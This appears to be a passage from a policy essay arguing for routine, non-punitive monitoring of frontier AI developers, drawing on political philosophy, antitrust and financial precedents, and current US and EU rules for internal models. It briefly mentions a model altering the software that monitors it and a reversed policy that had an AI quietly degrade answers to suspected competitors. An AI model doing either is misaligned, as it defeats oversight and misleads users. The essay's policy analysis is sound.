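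The definition leaves out how the master got his position. Whether he inherited it, bought it lawfully or won it at cards, the slave's situation is the same. This is the main reason for thinking that people who hold power should be accountable for it however they got it. If Developer A's model can get into other people's computers, and only the judgement of twenty people keeps it out, those twenty have the kind of power Pettit objects to, even if they are decent and would never use it.

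The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a more traditional idea of liberty, replied to Pettit in the 2008 essay collection *Republicanism and Political Theory*. They hold that people lose freedom when others prevent them from acting, or probably would if they tried to act, but not when others are merely able to interfere. Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone else in his community and could easily rule them, but has no wish to and goes to live alone in a cave. By Pettit's definition, the giant dominates the whole community. Kramer finds it much more natural to say that the villagers are as free as they ever were, because the giant almost certainly won't interfere with them.

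Pettit answers that if freedom depended on how likely interference is, a prisoner could make himself freer by flattering his guards until they left him alone, which seems absurd. Carter and Kramer reply that it matters which actions a person can combine. The flatterer may be able to walk in the yard, but he can't walk in the yard *and* tell the guards what he thinks of them, so his freedom is still limited. This reply answers the prisoner objection, and it also applies to AI. A ministry that relies on Developer A and therefore keeps quiet about a law the company dislikes has lost some freedom on both Pettit's account and theirs.

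They still disagree about a company that, like the giant, has great power and harmless intentions and doesn't cause anyone to change their behaviour. I think most readers will side with Carter and Kramer on the word "freedom", since the villagers can do everything they could do before. But their view supports monitoring more strongly than it first appears to. If the probability of interference is what counts, the villagers need some way to estimate it. Outsiders can't simply stipulate that Developer A is gentle, as Kramer does with his giant.

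People don't investigate every strong neighbour in case he turns violent, because they have long experience of neighbours and the police can overpower nearly all of them. There is no comparable record for companies with a withheld frontier model. The two theories would disagree again if monitoring showed that Developer A was very unlikely to interfere with anyone. Carter and Kramer could then be content with occasional checks. Pettit could not, because a slave who receives accurate reports about her master's good mood is still a slave. He would want people to be able to stop Developer A as well as watch it.

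Some people inside the industry accept the principle. Dean leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, though he wrote *These Parchment Barriers* in his own name. He shares the worry that machines could let rulers do without other people's cooperation, but he doesn't want power spread as widely as possible, since that could let any malicious person harm millions. He wants a balance in which no small set of actors "can dominate the rest", which is close to Pettit's ideal.

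Others think monitoring concedes too much to the companies. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* complains that nobody voted for this technology and that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build it. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by several democratic governments, though he thought it would take years. Obsolete's complaint is fair, but it is a reason to do more than monitor. Monitoring would still help, because voters deciding whether a company should build such a system would want to know what the company had already built.

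### Holding a company to account

To hold someone to account, people have to find out what he did, question him about it and be able to respond if his answers are bad. The last two are of little use without the first. Outsiders don't know what Developer A's best model can do, what it is working on or who directs it, so they wouldn't know what to ask.

Customers have little influence over a model they can't buy, and victims can't take the company to court unless they know what happened. This weakens the argument that the company already answers to its customers, the courts and its shareholders.

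Shareholders may have little power too. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes through a special class of stock, so all the other investors together can't outvote them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*. This isn't improper, since investors knew the terms when they bought. The column questions how far the company's trust will restrain the founders, who share a strong view of the company's mission. Even shareholders with a majority would represent the public poorly, because some things that could frighten outsiders would make the shares more valuable.

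Hadshar argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people can only join together to stop something if they can tell it is happening. Technology might change too fast for them to follow, she said, or powerful people might deliberately confuse them. She was answering an objection the host raised, that the checks will work when they are needed because hardly anybody wants a few people to run the world.

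Someone has to check that companies follow the rules they are given. Cotra favours two rules for AI developers, and notes that both would need a third party to verify compliance. Developers would have to sell any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. Apollo Research has asked for reports to the government on how much of the AI research loop companies have automated, according to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*. Officials would learn more about how an advantage compounds from even a few percentages a year than from any public ranking.

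Information doesn't produce accountability by itself, as the East India Company's letters showed. If the officials who receive Developer A's reports lack the expertise to understand them, or hope to work for the company later, the reports may create only an impression of control. Such reports could be worse than none if they stop other people from asking questions. This objection doesn't refute the premise, which is only that people need the information, not that it is enough.

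### Collingridge's dilemma

Developer A's managers might agree with everything so far and still argue that regulators should wait until the company has done something wrong. In most industries, waiting would be sensible. Regulators can wait for complaints about a bakery because bad bread does limited damage and the bakery will be no harder to close next year.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why waiting can go wrong. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. A commission that had foreseen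 smog and suburban sprawl could have planned towns differently at little cost, but fifty years later people's homes and jobs depended on the car.

A compounding lead makes both halves of the dilemma worse. Effects are harder to foresee when the technology is improving quickly, and a company that outpaces its rivals also becomes harder for others to restrain. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which suggests how long a careful investigation takes. If Developer A's lead grew as fast as in the most extreme illustration above, with φ at 2, an investigation of that length would begin when the company was twice as capable as Developer B and end when it was 3.7 times as capable. Officials would still have to agree on what to do. Forethought concludes that safeguards against AI-enabled coups must be in place before AI systems can help with one.

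This premise depends on feedback in AI research being strong enough to sustain itself, and central estimates suggest that it isn't yet. If the lead is going to fade, waiting does little harm. But someone has to find out whether it will fade, and the best evidence is inside the company. If Developer A keeps its rate of progress secret, it can't reasonably ask the public to assume that progress is slow.

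A better objection is that the dilemma would justify acting early on every new technology, since all of them have unknown effects. That would block many harmless inventions to stop a few harmful ones. Early rules can also address the wrong problem. The royal commission, for example, might have made rules to control the dust that cars raised.

Collingridge's own advice avoids most of this trouble. He recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse and constantly looking for signs that they were mistaken, because he didn't think better forecasting could resolve the dilemma. Monitoring suits that advice, since a government can stop collecting quarterly test results if they show nothing of interest, but can't easily restore a research programme it has banned. His dilemma is therefore a good argument for monitoring early, but a much weaker one for early bans, because nobody yet knows what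 to ban.

### What monitoring has to be worth

Even a sound reason for looking can cost more than it is worth. The expected benefit of monitoring is the chance of a harm, times its size, times the share of it that monitoring would avert. Take a 2 per cent chance of a harm of 1,000 units, and suppose that monitoring would avert a quarter of it:

0.02 × 1,000 × 0.25 = 5

If monitoring costs 1 unit, 4 units are left to cover its side effects. These numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the answer. The table shows what remains after subtracting the direct cost, with the harm still set at 1,000 units.

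| Chance of the harm | Monitoring averts 5% of it | Monitoring averts 25% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 0 | 4 |
| 4% | 1 | 9 |

The 4 per cent row is nonplus's figure for company leaders, adjusted for an even chance that the conditions behind it are met. People argue most about the chance of disaster, but the share that monitoring would avert is at least as uncertain, and nobody has measured it. That share should include only what monitoring adds to the work of the police, journalists and worried employees, and it is zero if nobody acts on what the monitors find.

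Side effects can easily use up the 4 units. Writing reports takes engineers away from research, and a small company may find the paperwork harder to bear than a large one does. More seriously, monitoring could create dangers as large as the one it guards against. A monitor's files could help a thief steal the model or a government seize it for its own ends. If this added only 0.4 percentage points to the chance of another 1,000-unit harm, the expected loss would be 0.004 × 1,000 = 4 units, leaving no net benefit. nonplus attributes most of the risk of extreme concentration to routes involving a head of government, so misuse by a government is a realistic concern.

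False alarms are another problem. Suppose that 2 per cent of companies like Developer A are heading for serious abuse, and that a monitor would flag about 80 per cent of those and about 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 companies, it would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 98, so about six alarms in seven would be false. The monitor could reasonably ask more questions after an alarm, but a government that shut companies down on an alarm alone would mostly be shutting down innocent ones.

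Some readers will object that anyone can justify anything by imagining a large enough harm. That is a good objection to arguments that multiply a one-in-a-billion chance by the value of the entire human future, but a 2 per cent chance is far larger, and engineers would not accept it for a bridge. The calculation can't establish that the chance is 2 per cent, however, and this is the least secure of the five premises. The calculation favours monitoring that is cheap, stores few secrets and adds something nobody else could have found out. It could count heavily against a burdensome scheme that stored every developer's research plans in one office.

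### Would fewer developers be safer?

Some people accept that concentration gives a few companies power and welcome it anyway. Three developers can agree to slow down more easily than nine can. If every pair needs its own agreement, three developers need three agreements and nine need 36. A developer with a comfortable lead also has time to spend on safety. Cotra admits that this is a problem for one obvious remedy for concentration, keeping several companies at the same level, because a tight race leaves less room for the work of keeping AI under control.

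In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski rejects the idea that a few companies should guard the technology for everyone's safety. He takes the dangers of AI seriously, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he argues that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safer because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. When a few closed laboratories control AI, most of the people who could do this work are excluded.

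Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly make the company's AI give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Researchers objected and Anthropic reversed it. He thinks the larger problem was that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. He wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons, with enough computing power for independent scientists to work at the frontier.

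Konwinski is persuasive about mistakes that outsiders can find in time to correct. The episode he describes ended well because people learned of the policy and complained. He says less about the coordination argument, and a well-funded commons would add another developer whose agreement the others would need. Error correction also works badly when nobody can undo the error. People made aviation safer by learning from crashes, but each crash left the rest of the world's aircraft flying.

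Having few developers may make it easier to slow down, but it also means that fewer people catch each company's mistakes. Neither point is an argument against monitoring. Three developers are easier to monitor than thirty, and if they promise one another to slow down, each needs to know that the other two have done so, as does any public that depends on the promise.

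## The difference between monitoring an advantage and punishing it

Developer A's managers might accept all five premises and still complain that monitoring penalises them for winning. Their engineers would spend days on government forms that they would not have received if they had built a worse model. The managers might also suspect that the forms were the first stage of a prosecution, as proved true for companies that cooperated with American investigators in the 1900s.

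### From registration to sanctions

The lightest step a government can take is to require Developer A to register, which means telling a public body that it trains frontier models. A government can also ask for regular reports, such as quarterly test results for the company's best model. Inspection goes further, because officials or their appointed examiners check the reports against the company's records or test the model themselves. A restriction limits what the company may do, for example by forbidding it to let the model alter the software that monitors for misbehaviour. The heaviest step is a sanction, such as a fine or a forced break-up, which governments impose because a company has done wrong.

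Registration, reports and inspections are monitoring, restrictions are neither monitoring nor punishment, and sanctions are punishment. This order is only a rough guide to how burdensome each measure is, since a small fine may hurt less than an inspection that occupies senior staff for weeks. The philosopher Joel Feinberg explained in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment expresses condemnation as well as causing hardship. For example, a quarantined patient loses more freedom than a shoplifter who pays a fine, but only the shoplifter is condemned.

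A company may still get a fine for refusing to send its reports. It can avoid the fine by sending them, and doesn't have to become less successful to do so.

A measure is monitoring, and not punishment under another name, if it passes six tests:

1. A company's size or capability triggers it, whether or not anyone suspects the company of a fault.
2. It implies no wrongdoing.
3. It binds every company over the threshold.
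4. Officials protect the information and use it only for purposes they stated beforehand.
5. It costs the company little.
6. Officials can restrict the company only after a separate finding, which the company can appeal.

A law covering "any developer with a lead of four months" would not mention fault, but it would apply only to Developer A, which could escape it by slowing down. A threshold based on what a model can do, or on the computing power used to train it, could also cover Developer B.

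A measure that fails a test for monitoring may still be good policy. A ban on using a model for cyberattacks, for example, isn't monitoring and needn't be called that. But a government that wants to impose a measure heavier than monitoring should have to justify that measure.

### Roosevelt's case for publicity

By 1901, a few giant companies, known as trusts, dominated several American industries, and many people wanted the government to break them up. President Theodore Roosevelt thought this was a mistake. In his *First Annual Message*, Roosevelt (1901) told Congress that much of the hostility to the new fortunes was unjustified, because people who got rich in legitimate business also benefited others. But he agreed with the public that "combination and concentration should be, not prohibited, but supervised and within reasonable limits controlled".

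Roosevelt wanted the government to start by inspecting the large corporations and making the facts known, which he called publicity. He thought no one could decide whether taxes or further regulation were necessary until that was done. He warned that laws based on fear and ignorance would probably be unwise, and might be so harmful that doing nothing would be better.

He also answered owners who thought their accounts were private. The law creates corporations and frees their owners from personal responsibility for the company's debts, so the public may ask for information in return. Even someone who shares Nozick's view of entitlement might accept this, since nobody has to form a corporation. But it is an incomplete argument for monitoring AI developers. Twenty rich friends who trained a frontier model as an ordinary partnership would have just as much power over everyone else without having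 asked the state for these benefits.

In his *Second Annual Message*, Roosevelt (1902) put the difference between monitoring and punishment in a sentence: "We draw the line against misconduct, not against wealth." He then claimed that publicity could not harm an honest corporation, which is too strong, since even an honest company has trade secrets to lose.

Congress created the Bureau of Corporations in February 1903. It could investigate almost any company that traded across state lines, except the railways, which already had their own regulator. It could summon witnesses and demand documents, and the president decided how much of its findings to publish. According to the *Report of the Commissioner of Corporations* (1904), the commissioner could not impose fines and had to go to a federal court even to enforce a demand for information. Unlike the railway regulator, which collected information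 mainly to enforce the law, the Bureau collected it to help Congress make law.

The Bureau also had a sensible policy of asking companies directly about business secrets. If the government was entitled to a fact, the company had to supply it, and if not, the Bureau promised not to use detective methods to find it out. The Bureau cost the government about $82,000 in its first 16 months.

On paper this was monitoring, except that the Bureau had no threshold for deciding which companies to examine. The president or Congress could therefore pick a target, and their choices soon made the Bureau look much more like an arm of the prosecution.

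### The meat-packers and Standard Oil

The House of Representatives asked the Bureau to investigate the meat-packing industry. As Winerman's *Origins of the FTC* (2003) recounts, the deputy commissioner hesitated, partly because the Justice Department was already investigating the same companies. After the Bureau obtained company documents, Roosevelt ordered it to share files with the government's litigators.

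The packers, now facing criminal charges, argued that the law had promised them protection from prosecution if they supplied evidence. The judge accepted this argument for the individual packers but not for their companies. Humphrey (1906), in *United States v. Armour & Co*, reasoned that Congress had created the Bureau chiefly to inform legislation, and that when an official with the power to compel an answer asks for one, he is already compelling it. If the packers had needed to resist until he issued a formal summons in order to be protected, the law would have rewarded obstruction.

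Roosevelt was furious and complained in his *Special Message* (1906) of 18 April that the Bureau could now prevent a prosecution merely by asking questions, even if the Justice Department had found its evidence independently. Congress narrowed the immunity that June.

Both men had identified a real problem. If anything a company tells a monitor can be used to convict its managers, they will disclose as little as possible. If disclosure protects them from conviction, managers who have broken the law can escape punishment by confessing to the monitor first. A government can limit both problems by deciding in advance how it may use the information, but Roosevelt's had made conflicting statements about this. The Bureau's 1904 report said its immediate aim was constructive legislation, not criminal prosecution, and JD Supra quotes Roosevelt describing its policy that year as "co-operation, not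 antagonism". Yet in December 1903, Roosevelt had told Congress that the information would also "aid the Executive in enforcing existing laws".

The Bureau's next big investigation, into the oil industry, was more successful. It found that Standard Oil was gaining at least $750,000 a year from secret railway rates, many of them clearly unlawful. On 4 May, Roosevelt reported in another *Special Message* (1906) that the railways had corrected most of these rates soon after the commissioner discovered them. No court had ordered them to. This is good evidence that monitoring can change behaviour without a sanction, although the railways may have acted because they feared one. The Bureau's findings also led Congress to strengthen the law against such rates.

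But the same message announced that the Justice Department would consider prosecutions. According to the summary of *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Rudolph Garfield*, the president asked Garfield, the Bureau's commissioner, for a list of cases and a list of the secret rates that had lasted until the report came out. The government sued to dissolve Standard Oil in 1906. The following year, the Bureau accused the company of deliberately destroying competition and said that fewer than a dozen men controlled the industry, according to the newspaper report *The Oil Trust Violates Law* (1907). In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up the company.

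On the Bureau's centenary, its successor, the Federal Trade Commission, credited the Bureau's work with having "facilitated the government's prosecution of Standard Oil" (FTC 2003). The case might have gone ahead without that work. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* credits the journalist Ida Tarbell's articles with much of the impetus behind the case.

Standard Oil is a poor comparison for Developer A, because the Court based its decision on unfair practices as well as a 90 per cent market share. The break-up also shows why we can't identify a punishment by its cost alone. The Court condemned the company, but the owners received shares in its successors, whose total value rose by 47 per cent within a year, according to Winerman.

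Still, the Bureau fails the test about how officials use information. A monitor should report some crimes it comes across. If a fire inspector finds a body in a cellar, he should call the police, and lawmakers can warn owners beforehand that he will. It is different if a prosecutor who already suspects the owner sends the inspector in to look for the body. The meat-packing case was much closer to that kind of search.

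A promise of confidentiality may not outlast the agency that made it, even if that agency kept it. When Congress replaced the Bureau with the Federal Trade Commission, the *FTC Act* of 1914 transferred the Bureau's staff, records and unfinished investigations to the new commission. The commission then held the files that companies had given the Bureau, and it could order those companies to stop unfair methods of competition, which the Bureau never could.

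### Monopolies won by a better product

American monopoly law, by contrast, leaves a successful company alone until someone accuses it of wrongdoing. The main early authority is *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on Alcoa, for decades the only American producer of new aluminium ingot. The court accepted that a company might become a monopolist through skill, foresight and industry, and said that such a company, "having been urged to compete, must not be turned upon when he wins".

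Alcoa lost anyway. It had increased its production from less than 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934, and no one else in the country had produced any. The court was willing to assume that the company had behaved honestly. But nothing had forced Alcoa to keep doubling its capacity before anybody else could enter the market, and the court could think of no more effective way to exclude rivals. By this reasoning, Developer A might also lose if it always bought chips before its competitors needed them, even at full price and without exclusive deals.

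The Supreme Court was more lenient towards successful companies in later decisions. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), it defined illegal monopolisation as possessing monopoly power and having wilfully acquired or maintained it, as opposed to growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it added that charging monopoly prices is lawful and even useful, because the prospect encourages companies to take risks. Developer A has no monopoly in any market and has excluded nobody, so these rulings pose little risk to it.

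This protects Developer A from punishment, but the public learns nothing from a rule about when to punish if nobody sues the company. The Alcoa court observed that judging monopolies by how well they behave would take "constant scrutiny and constant supervision, such as courts are unable to provide". Without information about how a large company behaves, a court has to either condemn it or leave it alone. A regulator that gathers this information can respond to what the company is actually doing.

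Regulation can even protect a successful company from lawsuits. The Supreme Court rejected the claim against Verizon partly because telecommunications regulators were already supervising the company. If Developer A submitted to routine inspection, it could make a similar argument against politicians who wanted to break it up as a precaution.

### Dominance as a reason for duties

In Europe, a company can acquire duties simply by becoming dominant. The European Commission fined Michelin's Dutch subsidiary over discounts that tied tyre dealers to the company. The European Court of Justice reviewed the case in 1983 and said that finding a company dominant was "not in itself a recrimination". Whatever the reasons for its dominance, the company has a special responsibility not to let its conduct damage competition.

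The Michelin judgment comes close to the view that people may have to answer for power they earned fairly. A small firm can offer some discounts that Michelin can't, because Michelin's discounts can keep competitors out. But a dominant firm's responsibility applies before any official has found it dominant, so a firm may have to guess whether it is. The judgment also created no system of regular reports, so the public may find out what the company was doing only after the Commission opens a case.

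Britain separates the label from the duties more clearly. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can give a large technology company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. When the authority gave Google's search business this status in October 2025, it stressed that it was not finding wrongdoing. A company with this status must report certain takeovers, but the authority must separately consult on and justify any rule about the company's conduct. The company can challenge the authority's decisions in a tribunal.

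The law is an imperfect example of monitoring. The authority chooses which companies to investigate, so two companies of similar size may get different treatment. The status also exists to make conduct rules possible, so a company has good reason to treat it as a warning. Yet the authority must make a case for a particular restriction before imposing it on a company with that status. Developer A would want this separation between status and restriction.

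The European Union removed that separation in its Digital Markets Act. A company is presumed to be a "gatekeeper" if its finances and number of users pass certain thresholds, though it can try to rebut the presumption. Six months after the Commission designates it, the company must comply with a long list of duties. For example, it may not rank its own products above those of rivals on its platform, and the Commission doesn't have to show that it ever did so.

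The EU has a serious reason to restrict large platforms before proving wrongdoing, because cases can take too long in a market that changes quickly. The Commission opened its investigation into Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, and Google's last appeal failed in 2024. Designating a company as a gatekeeper doesn't accuse it of wrongdoing, and the designation is based on size. But it imposes restrictions, so a government shouldn't describe it as monitoring. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, contested its designation, arguing that it was a challenger to the established platforms and not a gatekeeper. The EU's General Court rejected its case in July 2024.

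### Hedge funds and MetLife

The closest precedent for monitoring Developer A is in finance. Hedge funds, which invest money for institutions and wealthy people, can borrow so much that their failure would hurt banks and people who never invested in them. During the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators had little idea how much the funds owed or to whom. Congress responded in 2010 with a law under which funds above a certain size report confidentially to the government on Form PF.

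Fund managers must file Form PF if their funds are large enough, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing, and the largest managers report every quarter. The government uses the data to look for risks that no single fund can see, such as many funds making the same bet with money borrowed from the same few banks. The form doesn't limit how much a fund may borrow. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which collects the forms, can use them to investigate fund managers, so even this system doesn't fully separate monitoring from enforcement.

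The same law allowed a council of regulators to designate financial companies that aren't banks as systemically important, meaning that their collapse could threaten the whole economy. A company also doesn't have to have done anything wrong to be designated. But a designated company comes under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, and faces stricter financial requirements. In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, and MetLife sued to overturn the designation.

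In March 2016 a federal judge in Washington cancelled the designation. She held that the council had broken with its own guidance by failing to assess how likely MetLife was to get into serious difficulty, and that it should have considered what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018. General Electric had meanwhile sold most of its financial business, partly to escape designation. Companies don't usually sue or sell businesses just to avoid reporting requirements, so designation probably imposed heavier burdens than that.

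The council's defenders could say that the judge asked for the impossible, since regulators designate companies to guard against crises that nobody can predict. Officials would face the same difficulty with Developer A if they had to prove a risk before they could inspect. They can avoid it by requiring little evidence before demanding a simple report and much more before imposing a burdensome restriction. The council imposed supervision and stricter requirements in one decision, so it had to justify both at once.

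The table applies the six tests to these precedents.

| Precedent | Trigger is not fault | Implies no wrong | Binds all over threshold | Information protected | Low cost | Restriction needs separate finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Corporations | Partly | Partly | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| US monopoly law | No | No | Yes | Not relevant | No | Yes |
| Michelin's "special responsibility" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Partly | Partly |
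| UK strategic market status | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Form PF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic designation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| EU gatekeeper status | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |

Some of these entries are judgements that a lawyer could dispute. Form PF does best of the seven and is also the least famous, perhaps because companies rarely fight a measure that burdens them so little.

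### Is monitoring itself a penalty?

Developer A could reply that careful design doesn't solve the problem, because any regulator that demands information from a company takes something from it. The law recognises several versions of this complaint.

Trade secrets are the most concrete example of the difference between monitoring an advantage and punishing it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law under which pesticide makers gave the Environmental Protection Agency data on their products' safety. The agency could use one company's data to assess another's product and could publish some of the data. The Court agreed with Monsanto that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay for destroying their value. But the result depended on what the government had promised. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality, and companies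 that submitted data then could have a claim if the agency broke the guarantee. Companies that submitted data after 1978 knew the agency might use or disclose it and accepted this in return for permission to sell pesticides.

That bargain doesn't fit Developer A very well. Monsanto wanted to sell a product, while Developer A keeps its best model in-house and isn't asking for permission to do anything. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court also refused to treat ordinary commerce, in that case selling raisins, as a special favour that the government could exchange for people's property. So a law that made Developer A publish its secrets might well require compensation, whereas one that made it show them to an official in confidence would leave most of their value intact.

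Another complaint is that monitoring compels speech, at least in the United States, where the Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things. Courts generally allow the government to require plain facts but are suspicious when it makes companies take a position. In 2015 an appeals court confirmed that regulators couldn't force manufacturers to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a phrase about minerals that might have financed war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It left most of the reporting rule in place. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court found that California had probably gone too far by making social media companies explain how they defined hate speech and disinformation.

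Developer A could therefore object to a form that asked whether its model endangered democracy. It would have a much harder time objecting to one that asked how many people may give the model instructions without a colleague's approval. The Supreme Court was generous to such fact-finding in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), where it said that an agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law. (Morton Salt was already under an order to change its pricing, so the case is weaker support for monitoring a company with a spotless record.)

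Legal doctrine is less able to answer the complaint that investors may put less money into getting ahead if they expect the government to interfere with whoever does. The evidence suggests that this effect depends largely on who sees the information companies report. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) studied European rules that made companies above certain sizes publish their accounts. They found that publication discouraged innovation, apparently because competitors could learn from the accounts. The remaining innovation tended to be concentrated in a few large firms. A law meant to limit concentration could therefore increase it if the law exposed companies' information to their competitors.

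Publication can also do good with little harm. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) examines an American law that made mining companies include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already available on a government website, but injuries still fell by about 13 per cent, while productivity fell by about 1 per cent. Executives apparently paid more attention to accidents once their investors were likely to read about them.

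Neither study concerns confidential reports to an official. For those, the direct cost is mostly paperwork. When the American regulators introduced Form PF, they estimated that a large hedge fund manager would spend about 300 hours on its first filing and 140 on each later one. Four filings in the first year would take

300 + 3 × 140 = 720 hours

or less than half of one employee's working year. A report on a frontier model would be more technical, but even ten times as many hours would be the work of about four people, at a company that spends billions on chips.

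A leak could harm Developer A far more than the paperwork does. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a leak from the monitor helps Developer B and halves Developer A's four-month lead. The expected loss is 0.02 × 2 months, or a little over a day, which is tolerable. At a 25 per cent chance, it would be about two weeks, which the company could fairly call a penalty. Both percentages are invented. Officials can reduce the expected loss by not asking how the company trains its models.

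Monitoring might also discourage the company from learning about its own model. If it has to report every dangerous ability it finds, its managers may prefer not to look. A government can avoid this by requiring a fixed set of tests, so that the company gains nothing by not looking, and by treating an alarming result as a reason to ask questions, not as an offence.

### What this means for Developer A

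Suppose a government requires developers to register once their models pass a certain level of capability, and Developers A and B both qualify. Every three months, each reports its best model's test results, even if the model is unreleased, along with the share of its research that AI performs and the number of people who can direct the model alone. The law keeps the reports confidential and specifies which crimes, if any, officials may refer to prosecutors. This law passes all six tests. Developer A's lead affects the contents of its reports but not its duty to file them.

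Inspection can also be monitoring rather than punishment if every developer over the threshold gets the same routine visits. If inspectors visit only Developer A, or visit only after a newspaper has attacked it, the visits imply suspicion, whatever the inspectors write in their letter. Keeping the burden small is harder. A few days checking records is a small burden, but months with full access to the company's research would need a stronger reason, such as a report that didn't match the records.

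If the government wants to stop Developer A from using its model to build a successor, it should have to show why, and the company should be able to appeal. But an appeal can take a long time. MetLife waited 15 months between its designation and the judge's ruling. If Developer A's capability doubles every four months, it would grow about 13-fold in that time (2^(15/4) ≈ 13). Suspending the restriction during an appeal could make the restriction useless, but keeping it in place could cause an innocent company to lose its lead. A temporary order that expires unless officials prove their case within a few weeks would limit both harms, though it would not eliminate either.

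No finding or appeal would justify a fine for being four months ahead, since that isn't an offence.

Now suppose the third quarterly report shows that one of Developer A's twenty decision-makers has used the model alone at night 40 times, and that the records of those sessions have been deleted. This doesn't prove a crime, since the person may have been testing the model at a quiet time and the deletions may have been automatic. The regulator can ask for an explanation and then send an inspector. If the explanation is poor, it can seek an order requiring two people to approve each use. It should not announce that it has caught a criminal. The law should specify in advance where evidence will go if the regulator later finds that one of the twenty did commit a crime, so that the company already knows.

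## How AI developers are monitored now, and what has been proposed

California already requires the largest AI developers to report to the state, normally every three months, on the catastrophic risks of using their own models in-house. These reports seem similar to the ones imagined for Developers A and B, but because they only have to cover those risks, a company could file honest summaries for years without revealing how far ahead it was.

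### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it annually, and send confidential quarterly summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who report risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

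*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how SB 53 and three other laws or proposals treated internal models as of January 2026. It notes that California's officials get summaries without the test data behind them, and that no independent party has to check those summaries. The state also keeps no register of developers. Because the main duties apply only above a revenue threshold, a company that sold almost nothing, was funded by investors and used its models only in-house could escape those duties, though its power would be the hardest for outsiders to see.

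New York's RAISE Act also requires quarterly summaries of internal use. It adds a register of developers and cuts the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, but Kwon and Casper found no protection for whistleblowers in it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so as of December 2026 most of its duties have not yet begun. In June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* listed Illinois's SB 315 with the other two as a transparency bill that Anthropic had backed.

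Unlike most rules, the California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use. Some of their duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. Developer A's best model uses a great deal of computing power, but only about twenty people direct it, so the company's lawyers could argue either way.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials much more power to follow up. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer, test the model and require changes, and the Commission can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026.

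A developer's most detailed document, the Model Report, is due when the developer puts a model on the market. For a model kept in-house, according to Kwon and Casper, officials mainly get a high-level description of the developer's safety policies, plus reports of serious incidents. The Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts only systems that the company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Developer A might claim this exemption because its best model mostly does research, but the claim would fail once the company used the model for anything else. It might also argue that a model running only in California was never put into service in Europe.

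### Three gaps in the rules for internal models

Kwon and Casper trace these difficulties to rules that lawmakers borrowed from product regulation, where a company first develops something and then sells it. They identify three gaps:

- **Scope.** The rules often leave it unclear whether internal use counts at all, or where exempt research ends and ordinary operation begins.
- **Timing.** Companies assess a model at fixed points, but they can retrain an internal model or connect it to other systems at any time. The EU requires a new assessment after a material change, and the company decides what is material.
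- **Information.** Regulators can't tell which internal models exist, what they can do or how companies use them unless the companies disclose it.

The timing of reports matters more as AI progress speeds up. If Developer A's capability doubles every four months, its best model becomes about 68 per cent more capable between one quarterly report and the next (2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68).

Officials need information to start an investigation, but they can often get it only by investigating. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, illustrates this problem. It would let regulators demand a company's code, data and weights, but they would have to know which company to ask, and they could enforce the law only once the company released a system to outsiders. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants, and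 with medicine, where companies must submit their plans for drug trials before testing begins. Unlike a drug trial, though, an internal model that changes every week has no clear starting date.

### The White House Accord

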